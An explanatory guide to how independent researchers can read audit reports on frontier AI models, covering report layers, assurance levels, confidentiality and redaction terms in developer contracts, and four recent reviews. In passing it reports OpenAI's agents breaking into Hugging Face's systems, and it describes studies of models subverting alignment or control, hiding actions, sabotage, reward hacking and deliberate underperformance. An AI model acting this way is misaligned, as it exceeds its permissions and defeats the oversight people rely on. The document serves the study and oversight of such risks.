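# How independent researchers can get access to audit reports on frontier AI models

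## What a frontier audit report is and who reads it

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body examines one of the most capable AI models or the company that builds it. It looks at material the public cannot see, such as unreleased versions of a model, internal test results and interviews with staff, and reports what it finds. The company usually receives the full report and the public a shorter version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and judged that auditing in the paper's full sense did not yet exist, although it placed a few recent reviews at the lowest level of its scale.

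### Terms

Brundage and colleagues call an AI system "frontier" if it is general-purpose and performs at most a year behind the best current systems on a wide range of capability tests. A model can therefore stop being frontier as other systems improve, even if it stays the same. The developer is the company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends the abilities of an existing one. The term excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

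The same paper defines an audit in general as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit's purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Frontier AI auditing also requires the examiner to be a third party with deep access to non-public information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" more loosely, for any formalised evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, including a developer's evaluation of its own model.

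The auditor is the outside body, which developers also call an "evaluator" or "assessor". In November 2026 OpenAI named four auditors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all research organisations that test AI models for safety risks. Some auditors send embedded evaluators, staff who work inside the developer for a period with some of the access employees have. An outside auditor may not be fully independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the audit team and can choose which employees the team speaks to.

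An independent researcher is a person or group who took no part in the audit, has no tie to the developer, and wants to read and use the report. Examples include an academic who studies whether safety tests are reliable and a policy analyst who compares companies.

Permission to read an audit report does not include permission to test the model, or vice versa. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model and publish the results without seeing an audit report. But these tests cover only the released product, which Brundage and colleagues expect to reveal less over time, because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. A researcher who reads the full report learns about versions of the model that no outsider can query, but only what the auditor chose to test and write down. The auditor's own access also limits what readers can learn.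 If the auditor saw the model only through an API, the interface through which software sends queries and receives answers, the report can contain little about training beyond what the developer's staff told the auditor.

### The layers of a report

The innermost layer is the evidence the auditor works from. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor might examine on site: logs of what AI agents did inside the company, incident reports, board minutes, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), staff interviews, and the monitoring systems, which the auditor can try to defeat. Much of this may never leave the developer's premises, since the agreement can forbid taking copies off site and require the auditor to work on the developer's devices.

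The auditor uses this evidence to write the full report, which includes the confidential material that supports its conclusions. The report contains some of the working evidence, but not necessarily all of it. Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the reasoning for each conclusion, and the auditor to document the underlying evidence and analysis separately where that would not compromise the tests. Test questions, for example, lose their value once a developer can train a model on them.

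A redacted report is the full report with passages removed. The redactions may cover a few names or most of the evidence. For example, Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the auditor at least state whether the redactions are material to its conclusions.

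The outermost layer is the public summary, which Charnock and colleagues describe as covering the scope, main findings, auditor's access, limitations and recommendations, without the detailed supporting evidence. A summary may take less work to prepare and remove sensitive material from than a detailed report, but outsiders cannot assess the evidence behind its conclusions. Developers and auditors can also publish less than a summary, or nothing. A bare statement that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, omits the findings, and Charnock and colleagues warn that people could take it as a sign that all was well.

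### Who would get which version

Brundage and colleagues set out what the report itself should contain:

- the scope, meaning the risks the auditor assessed, what it left out and why (lack of resources, say, or a refusal of access)
- the level of assurance at which the auditor gives its conclusions
- the conclusions, with any reservations
- the reasoning behind each conclusion
- recommendations for fixing the problems it found
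- detailed documentation of the analysis and findings, as far as confidentiality and the integrity of the audit allow.

The level of assurance rates how much confidence the audit supports, from AAL-1 to AAL-4 (for "AI Assurance Level"). At AAL-1, the auditor typically spends a few weeks with API access and some internal information, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months, reads internal documents, interviews staff and relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which the paper describes as not yet feasible, require continuing access extensive enough to expose most concealment and, at AAL-4, deliberate deception by the company.

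Under the paper's proposal, the developer's board and relevant executives should receive the full report, and in some cases regulators should too. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. Everyone else should have a standardised public summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could publish its summary with an attestation, a signed statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Disagreements over redaction would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

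That public summary includes the first three items on the list of contents but omits the reasoning, the recommendations and the documentation. Elsewhere, the paper uses the looser phrase "summarized or redacted versions" for what outsiders would get, so a developer could publish more and still follow the proposal, but would not have to.

This scheme has no separate tier for independent researchers, who receive only what customers, journalists and the general public receive. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for withholding details from the public: many are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expert judgement. The need for expert judgement is little reason to exclude specialists in model evaluation. Confidentiality is still a concern, because expertise doesn't guarantee discretion, so anyone who wants to add a tier for researchers has to protect confidential details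 with a contract, a controlled reading room or some other safeguard.

The omission also fits poorly with the paper's first recommendation, which asks companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality. Watchdogs would check whether audit reports give enough method for others with similar access to reproduce the claims, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Nobody can check either if a report gives only the audit's scope, level and conclusion. The authors may expect an official overseer of auditors to read the reports closely, since at AAL-3 they would have an oversight body receive unredacted reports. But they were still urging policymakers to create such a body when they wrote, and it would be a single reader with its own priorities.

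Charnock and colleagues instead propose that embedded auditors publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with findings and supporting evidence, and that the developer have only a narrow right to redact. Researchers would gain a great deal from this, even without provisions specifically for them. They would still not see what the developer redacted, and how much that would be is in dispute. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what auditors publish, but Anthropic called this account inaccurate for some of its discussions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

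### What a researcher needs beyond the summary

Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit, which says that in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A summary like this would read the same whether the auditor had searched hard or only lightly. To check the reasoning, a researcher would need to know which version of the model the auditor tested, whether the safety filters were on, which attacks the auditor tried, how much effort it put into drawing out the model's abilities, and what "reliably" meant in numbers.

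Reproducing an audit takes more than the report. By the paper's standard, other auditors with the unredacted report should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, given the same access. A researcher with only the report could probably reproduce part of the work, for instance by rescoring transcripts or rerunning the statistics if the report includes the data, but could not repeat a test on a model that only the auditor could access. Some of the material would be unsafe to share even among specialists. In biosecurity, for example, test questions and answer keys can contain dangerous information.

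To compare developers, a researcher needs many reports in a similar form. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, shows what researchers can do with published reports. The team collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models, and classed 211 of them as adverse findings that might amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of the 179 findings that met the team's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. From that record alone, a researcher can't distinguish a company that fixed a problem and told only its auditor from one that ignored it. Doing so would require the fuller reports or follow-up reports.

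Developers also differ in what they promise to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers' written commitments on transparency about evaluation results. Anthropic scores highest at 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft each score 64%, Google DeepMind scores 43%, and the lowest score is 0%. All 12 score zero on a commitment to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. The scores date from December 2025, so the zeros may be out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose heads voiced support for auditors' editorial freedom in September 2026.

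Published reports also lack a good deal that need not be secret. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. By their list, 13 came from developers, mostly technical papers and system cards (the documents in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and risks), and seven from Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes. They looked for three general principles: whether the writers justified their methods, stated their assumptions and acknowledged limitations. They also looked for six features:

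- who the auditors were
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- the integrity of the process, which covers how the auditors were selected, who paid them and any conflicts of interest
- what review the work went through.

Each item scored 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

The average was 0.86. Limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15) scored highest. Access and resources averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access, computing power or time the auditors had. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. Only three included anything on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those passages were mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Those three reports came from developers, and all seven reports from outside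 bodies scored zero on integrity. None of the 20 set out obsolescence criteria, which are the changes to a model or its use that would make the findings out of date.

The scale behind these figures is coarse, and it measures how complete the reporting is, regardless of the quality of the tests. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Nearly two-thirds of the sample is developers' own work, so the averages describe public reporting on frontier models in general more than audits in the strict sense. They also don't cover confidential versions, in which auditors may well have recorded their access and contract terms in full. The gap is still serious for outside readers, because information about access and conflicts of interest would help them most in deciding how far to trust conclusions they cannot check.

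The same team interviewed ten experts who design, write or study evaluations. In the experts' experience, other auditors use the reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers are short of time and technical background and tend to read only for the overall picture. If that is right, the people best able to use a full report are a small group of experts, so controlled access for them is easier to imagine than full publication.

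A later reporting template, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), has fields for which audiences received the results at each stage and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. An auditor who filled in those fields would at least tell researchers that a fuller version exists and who has it.

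## What audit contracts allow to be published

An auditor signs a contract with the developer before seeing anything confidential, and that contract largely determines what others can read afterwards. Few of these contracts are public. An appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed terms with four auditors for its first embedded assessments. The parties published summaries of some of those terms, and these summaries may differ in detail from the contracts. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms comes from the company's replies to Reuters in October 2026.

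### What the auditor must keep secret

The 2025 excerpts define confidential information as nearly everything the auditor learns about OpenAI's business, products and research during the work. The definition also covers the auditor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The auditor may not disclose any of this to others, except information that is already public, that the auditor already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else.

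An auditor's findings are therefore secret by default. An auditor bound by such a contract cannot show its full report to a university researcher without OpenAI's consent, even if the auditor is willing and the researcher offers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The contract terms are confidential too, so the auditor also needs permission to explain what it had to leave out. OpenAI disclosed some of the terms when it published the excerpts, but it calls them illustrative, so readers can't tell which auditor signed which clause.

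The excerpts do allow auditors to use their work for research and academic publication, on three conditions:

- the use is not commercial
- it discloses no confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand
- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing.

The ban on commercial use would presumably stop an auditor from selling its report to subscribers without a separate agreement.

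In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. This excerpt uses different defined terms from the others, so it may come from another kind of contract and may not apply to every auditor. Where it does apply, it helps little with current models, because most two-year-old reports would describe models that no longer count as frontier. Old reports could still help researchers study how audit methods have changed or check whether auditors' past judgements held up. Even after confidentiality ends, the clause doesn't require the auditor to release the report.

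### Results from unreleased models

The 2025 excerpts have a special rule that makes what OpenAI calls non-public models confidential, along with their outputs and any work the auditor produced by using them. The rule depends on the model's status on the date the auditor proposes to publish, so some results leave this category once OpenAI releases the model. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, so an early training checkpoint or a version without safeguards stays non-public after the finished product is released.

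Those versions are often the most informative. OpenAI notes that outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety tried models both with and without safety mitigations. A test without mitigations gives some idea of what a user could do after getting past them, but under these terms the auditor needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the result. Readers may see only the result for the version with mitigations, and can learn little from it about how much that result depends on them.

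The limit is stricter in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff are to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test). They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results related to internal-only models. Suppose they find that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one. They could publish the first result but not the second, which OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still learn.

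This is a large loss for researchers, who have no other way to study internal models.

### The developer's review of the draft

Once the auditor has a draft, the developer reads it. OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidentiality and check facts. The fact-checking can benefit readers, since a developer may notice, for example, that the auditor has misdescribed the model version it tested. But the clause in the excerpts requires OpenAI's written approval and doesn't list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for an answer.

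The clause was applied in practice. METR (2026) stated in a note on independence, at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR said this was because the information it had received was sensitive. It is still notable that a communications department was involved, because its usual job is to protect the company's public image, which has little to do with confidentiality or accuracy.

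In a survey of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outsiders may publish results without its approval if they independently tested a released model. Results from testing before release need prior approval. When OpenAI reports an outside evaluation in its own system card, it prints excerpts that the two sides have agreed on or written, and it has the final say over the content.

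A system card's account of an outside test is therefore best read as the developer's selection. The auditor's own post is a better source, but where the developer had to approve it, readers can't see what changed between draft and publication or how long approval took. If a developer can refuse approval, the published reports may also be more favourable than the full set, and nobody outside can measure the difference. OpenAI has approved much outside work, including reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. These show that auditors can publish under the approval clause, but not how often it has caused a report to be withheld or softened.

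### Redactions, and the right to mention them

The embedded assessments of November 2026 mostly let the developer request removals from the report rather than approve its text. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before release and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by thezvi, also let OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

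That last condition helps, but it rules out only a motive, which is hard to prove. A developer that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence for it. Even a developer acting in good faith will often want to remove evidence that matters. A person with knowledge of past dealings between developers and auditors told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

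Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. One of the project's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to do so. A convincing answer would have to describe the training, which is also what a competitor would most like to read about. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. The first is probably at greater risk of redaction.

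If the two sides disagree, Transluce can escalate from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body outside management can check whether a redaction hid something serious. The committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted redaction disputes to go to arbitration.

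A reader who knows about a redaction is much better off than one who doesn't. The contracts differ on this point:

- Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Transluce may state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could not independently disclose the redactions in their review of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

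Apollo's wording is stronger than Transluce's. Suppose an auditor reads fifty transcripts in which a model hides its actions, and OpenAI removes them all from the report. The auditor's conclusion doesn't change, because it has seen the transcripts, but readers can no longer check whether the auditor interpreted them correctly. Apollo can tell readers this. On a literal reading of Transluce's summary, the auditor might have nothing to declare, though in practice it may well be able to mention the removal.

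Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and it describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right to report on its access. It can request more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. From these disclosures, researchers can learn that the missing material exists and roughly what it concerns, though not what it contains, so they can ask the developer for something specific.

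### What employees tell the auditor

Embedded auditors can talk to the people who build and test the models, which is one of the main advantages of being on site. But Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This attestation comes from the developer and concerns what its staff said, unlike the statement in which an auditor vouches for a developer's public summary.

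In practice, the clause might work like this. An engineer mentions to Apollo's staff that a safety monitor was off for two weeks in the spring. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this formally. If OpenAI does, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for logs of the gap and report what it finds, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, or Apollo can't access them, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and that this left a question open. It is unclear how much Apollo could reveal about the subject of that question.

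There are decent reasons for such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and readers could take a casual remark for the company's position. Staff might also speak more freely if they know the auditor won't quote them. But the rule leaves only the company's official account and whatever the documents show. Outsiders often most need to hear about doubts and disagreements among the staff, which are hard to document and unlikely to get an attestation.

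Other restrictions may prevent some conversations altogether. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the auditors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about safety practices would have good reason to stay quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and objected that no auditor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that auditors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved, and that the auditors have a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally.

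According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They know the process well because they worked closely with METR on an earlier investigation, but they are also in dispute with OpenAI. The attestation clause gives their argument some support, though it does make OpenAI's refusals visible if the auditor knows what to ask about.

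### Who decides whether to publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

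Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had made clear, in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that the evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

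The sources were anonymous and described negotiations that were changing daily, so their account doesn't settle what either company finally wanted. The published terms are better evidence. OpenAI's reply fits what Transluce and Apollo announced a month later. It also marks a change from June, when OpenAI required approval of METR's whole post. It fits less well with the summer's monitoring review, in which the reviewers could not independently disclose redactions. That review may have followed an older practice, since METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

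Anthropic has different terms for auditors it hasn't worked with before. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A newcomer is more likely to misread a test result, so the right to comment makes sense. The need for approval is less clear. It lets a developer stop an accurate report, and a developer that spots an error can already point it out and publish a rebuttal if the auditor won't correct it.

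As a result, two reports on Anthropic's models could look alike but deserve different degrees of trust. If a new firm's report is favourable, the reader can't rule out that an unfavourable one would have stayed unpublished. The rule also gives new firms a reason to be agreeable until they have established that working relationship. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, described similar pressure on evaluators in general, telling Reuters they know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. In September Anthropic said that the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still under discussion.

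The dispute over editorial control may get more attention than it deserves. A developer can give the auditor full control over the wording and still remove most of the evidence if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough. The contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Transluce has editorial control but still can't publish results from internal-only models. The definition of confidential information and the procedure for disputes are better guides to how much an outsider will be able to read than a promise of editorial independence.

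Audit terms can also affect when findings are published. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for publication and responsible disclosure periods. In security research, responsible disclosure means that whoever finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before making it public. This delay is sensible for a vulnerability that attackers could use, but it means a report may describe a system that the developer has since changed. Researchers therefore need the date of the test as well as the date of publication.

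### What auditors ask for

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

By that measure, OpenAI's new terms are strongest on control of findings, where Apollo and Transluce both have substantial rights, with exceptions for confidential material. The terms are weaker on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, the phrase OpenAI's chief executive used in September.

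The terms that Transluce lists do not include protection from retaliation. Most obviously, OpenAI could respond to a critical report by ending the relationship. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot, so Transluce has no fee to lose, but it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. The two sides have not settled the details of that assessment, and OpenAI could lose interest without giving a reason. This pressure can affect a report before any contract clause applies. After an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

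The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce intends to use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. That could help readers even where a developer doesn't grant everything auditors want. If several auditors described their conditions in the same format, a researcher could see which of them had worked under tighter restrictions. Staufer and colleagues looked for information on access and conflicts of interest in published reports and found that much of it was missing.

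OpenAI has proposed a baseline of its own for the content of reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that standards require enough detail on:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- the tasks, and the skills or failures they test
- the exact system, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, such as tokens, attempts, time and cost
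- the methods used to draw out the model's abilities
- the checks for problems that could distort the result, such as reward hacking or deliberate underperformance.

This list is close to what an independent researcher needs to judge a conclusion. OpenAI qualifies it with "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so the list doesn't bind the company to publish any of these details. It still gives an auditor a good argument in a dispute over redactions, because OpenAI would have to explain why it wanted to remove something it had publicly recommended including.

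### Should every auditor get the same terms?

Mother Jones objected that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI could not dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Apollo has four months, while Transluce has six weeks. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will use tools that analyse a model's internal workings to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish findings as the work goes on.

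ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's answer that auditors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". The company argues that some investigations require long work on site with sensitive systems, while others deal mainly with released models or public documents. It also told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

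This is a reasonable defence of different access, up to a point. Apollo can't study the incentives in training without training records, while Transluce doesn't need many of those records to review the quality of a set of tests. Giving everyone everything would increase the risk of leaks for little benefit. But the defence is weak on who decides what an evaluation needs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work is narrower than METR's own proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. METR presumably had a fair idea of what its evaluation needed. OpenAI may have had good reasons to start smaller, such as cost or security, but those reasons concern OpenAI's needs rather than the evaluation's.

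The subject of an assessment is a much weaker explanation for differences in publication terms. It doesn't explain why Apollo may describe how redactions affect readers, while Transluce's stated right covers only its own conclusions. Nor does it readily explain why their terms differ on unreleased models. Apollo will have access to such models and plans to report publicly on behaviour during internal use, though OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce also gets access to an unreleased model but can publish nothing about it. Perhaps the models differ in sensitivity, or OpenAI will redact so much of Apollo's report that the result is similar. Even so, case-by-case redaction with a right to explain its effects would give readers more information than a blanket ban, and OpenAI has already accepted that approach with Apollo.

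Goodfire is a partial exception. As thezvi remarks, its work is more like consulting than auditing if its main audience is inside OpenAI. In that case, outsiders shouldn't expect a full public report or count the work as an audit when assessing how much independent scrutiny OpenAI receives.

Uneven terms have some merit at this early stage. A developer that had to offer everyone identical terms might choose the most restrictive set. With uneven terms, Transluce can cite Apollo's wording when it negotiates its next assessment, and auditors at other companies can do the same. They can do this only because the parties published the terms, which the 2025 excerpts would have kept confidential.

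The differences make audits harder for researchers to compare, a problem that better disclosure could reduce but not remove. If Apollo's report mentions no problem with an internal model, that is weak evidence that Apollo found none, or that any it found were redacted, but the same omission from Transluce's report is no evidence at all. Comparisons between companies could become even harder. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Separate teams would then examine each company under separate contracts, and only readers with access to several of their reports could combine the findings.

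## What outsiders could read in four recent reviews

Four reviews from 2025 and 2026 show how much outsiders get to read under contracts of this kind:

- METR's review of a safety report that Anthropic wrote about its own models in 2025
- an investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models
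- a pilot that same summer in which METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents
- a test of a Google model by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), using questions that Google could not see.

| | Anthropic's risk report | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI monitoring pilot | Google DeepMind pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | METR | Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | AVERI |
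| For how long | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Six days over three visits | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Within July and August 2026 |
| Who received the full text | METR, which read Anthropic's unredacted report | OpenAI, which gave feedback before publication | OpenAI (61 pages) | Google |
| What the public got | Anthropic's redacted report, an internal review and METR's review | The investigators' report, with redactions | A broad summary | An account of the method, without a safety score |
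| Who redacted | Anthropic, in its own report | OpenAI | OpenAI had the right to | The results stayed confidential as a whole |
| Were readers told of redactions? | Yes, at each place, and METR assessed them | Yes, if the investigators thought them important | The reviewers could not disclose them independently | Readers know that a confidential report exists |

Anthropic wrote the confidential text in its case, and METR read it and published comments. Outsiders could therefore read Anthropic's argument with some passages missing, along with a specialist's opinion of the full text. In the other three cases, the auditor wrote the report and the developer received it.

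The Anthropic and Hugging Face reviews gave readers more, in one respect, than the public summary Brundage and colleagues propose, because much of the reasoning is public too. The summary of the monitoring pilot is closer to the proposal. The Google pilot gave readers less, because they never learned how the model performed.

### How METR vouched for text the public cannot see

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 model might act on its own against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk as very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for a kind of safety case that its policy may require for more capable models. Part of the argument depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and the company did not want to publish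 all the training details.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent a small METR team the draft on 20 August, together with the redactions it planned and the wording it would put in their place. METR could therefore compare the text the public would see with the original. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four points:

- what kind of material the company had removed, and how much
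- whether the reasons it gave in public were good ones
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of the removed material mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the progress of some internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that one or the other applied to each removed passage. METR thought publishing the passages would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm.

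METR said the only redactions material to its view of the report's claims were an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into training Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR advised Anthropic to summarise this material. Readers of the final report learn that Anthropic shared the estimate and some of the details, but not what they were. METR considered that appropriate.

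Anthropic marked every redaction, and METR confirmed this, so a reader who has never seen the original needn't wonder whether unmarked paragraphs had text removed. The reader also knows which claims depend on hidden evidence. Someone who doubts that Opus 4 was as limited as Anthropic said can see that METR's agreement relied partly on figures nobody else can check, and give it less weight. A reader with only a redacted report would have to guess at both the completeness of the unmarked text and the role of the hidden evidence.

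The arrangement is useful only if the trusted reader can also report unwelcome findings. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but its published review lists nine minor and three significant issues with the argument. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR says the company made no changes, and that both sides understood the purpose was to prevent leaks rather than approve conclusions. That understanding was informal, so a developer with a worse report to defend might have interpreted it differently.

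METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A university researcher could have asked the same question after the report was published, but Anthropic would have had less reason to investigate.

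### What a trusted reader cannot replace

METR could confirm what the redacted text said much more easily than whether it was true. It could not directly verify Anthropic's effective compute estimates, which were among the few redacted facts that affected its judgement, so the public still has to trust Anthropic for those figures.

METR tried to test the company's statements by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions and comparing the two accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is a small sample. METR published the list of assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so other specialists can judge little beyond whether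 the questions were good.

Other experts might also disagree with METR's reading. Bowman and colleagues note that Anthropic's core report team does not endorse every concern that METR and the internal reviewers raised, and that more discussion might have resolved some of the differences. All three groups had access to evidence beyond the public text. If they could disagree about what it showed, an academic with the same access might well have reached a fourth view, which a single trusted reader couldn't have provided.

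METR judged only whether a redaction mattered to the risk of sabotage. The redacted passages on filtering training data were immaterial by that test, but they might be the most useful part of the document for a researcher who studies data filtering. A reviewer's statement that nothing important is missing therefore holds only for the subject of the review.

Outsiders also saw little of how the argument had changed. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic then fixed. A researcher who wants to know what developers tend to get wrong in a first draft would learn more from that version than from the final one.

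Later reviews have partly addressed this. METR (2026) applied the same four tests to Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted text. Anthropic was revising the report at the time, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It also promised to publish an update if changes in the revised public text materially affected its opinions. This promise matters because a developer can edit a report after a trusted reader has vouched for it.

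The practice has become fairly regular. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November 2026.

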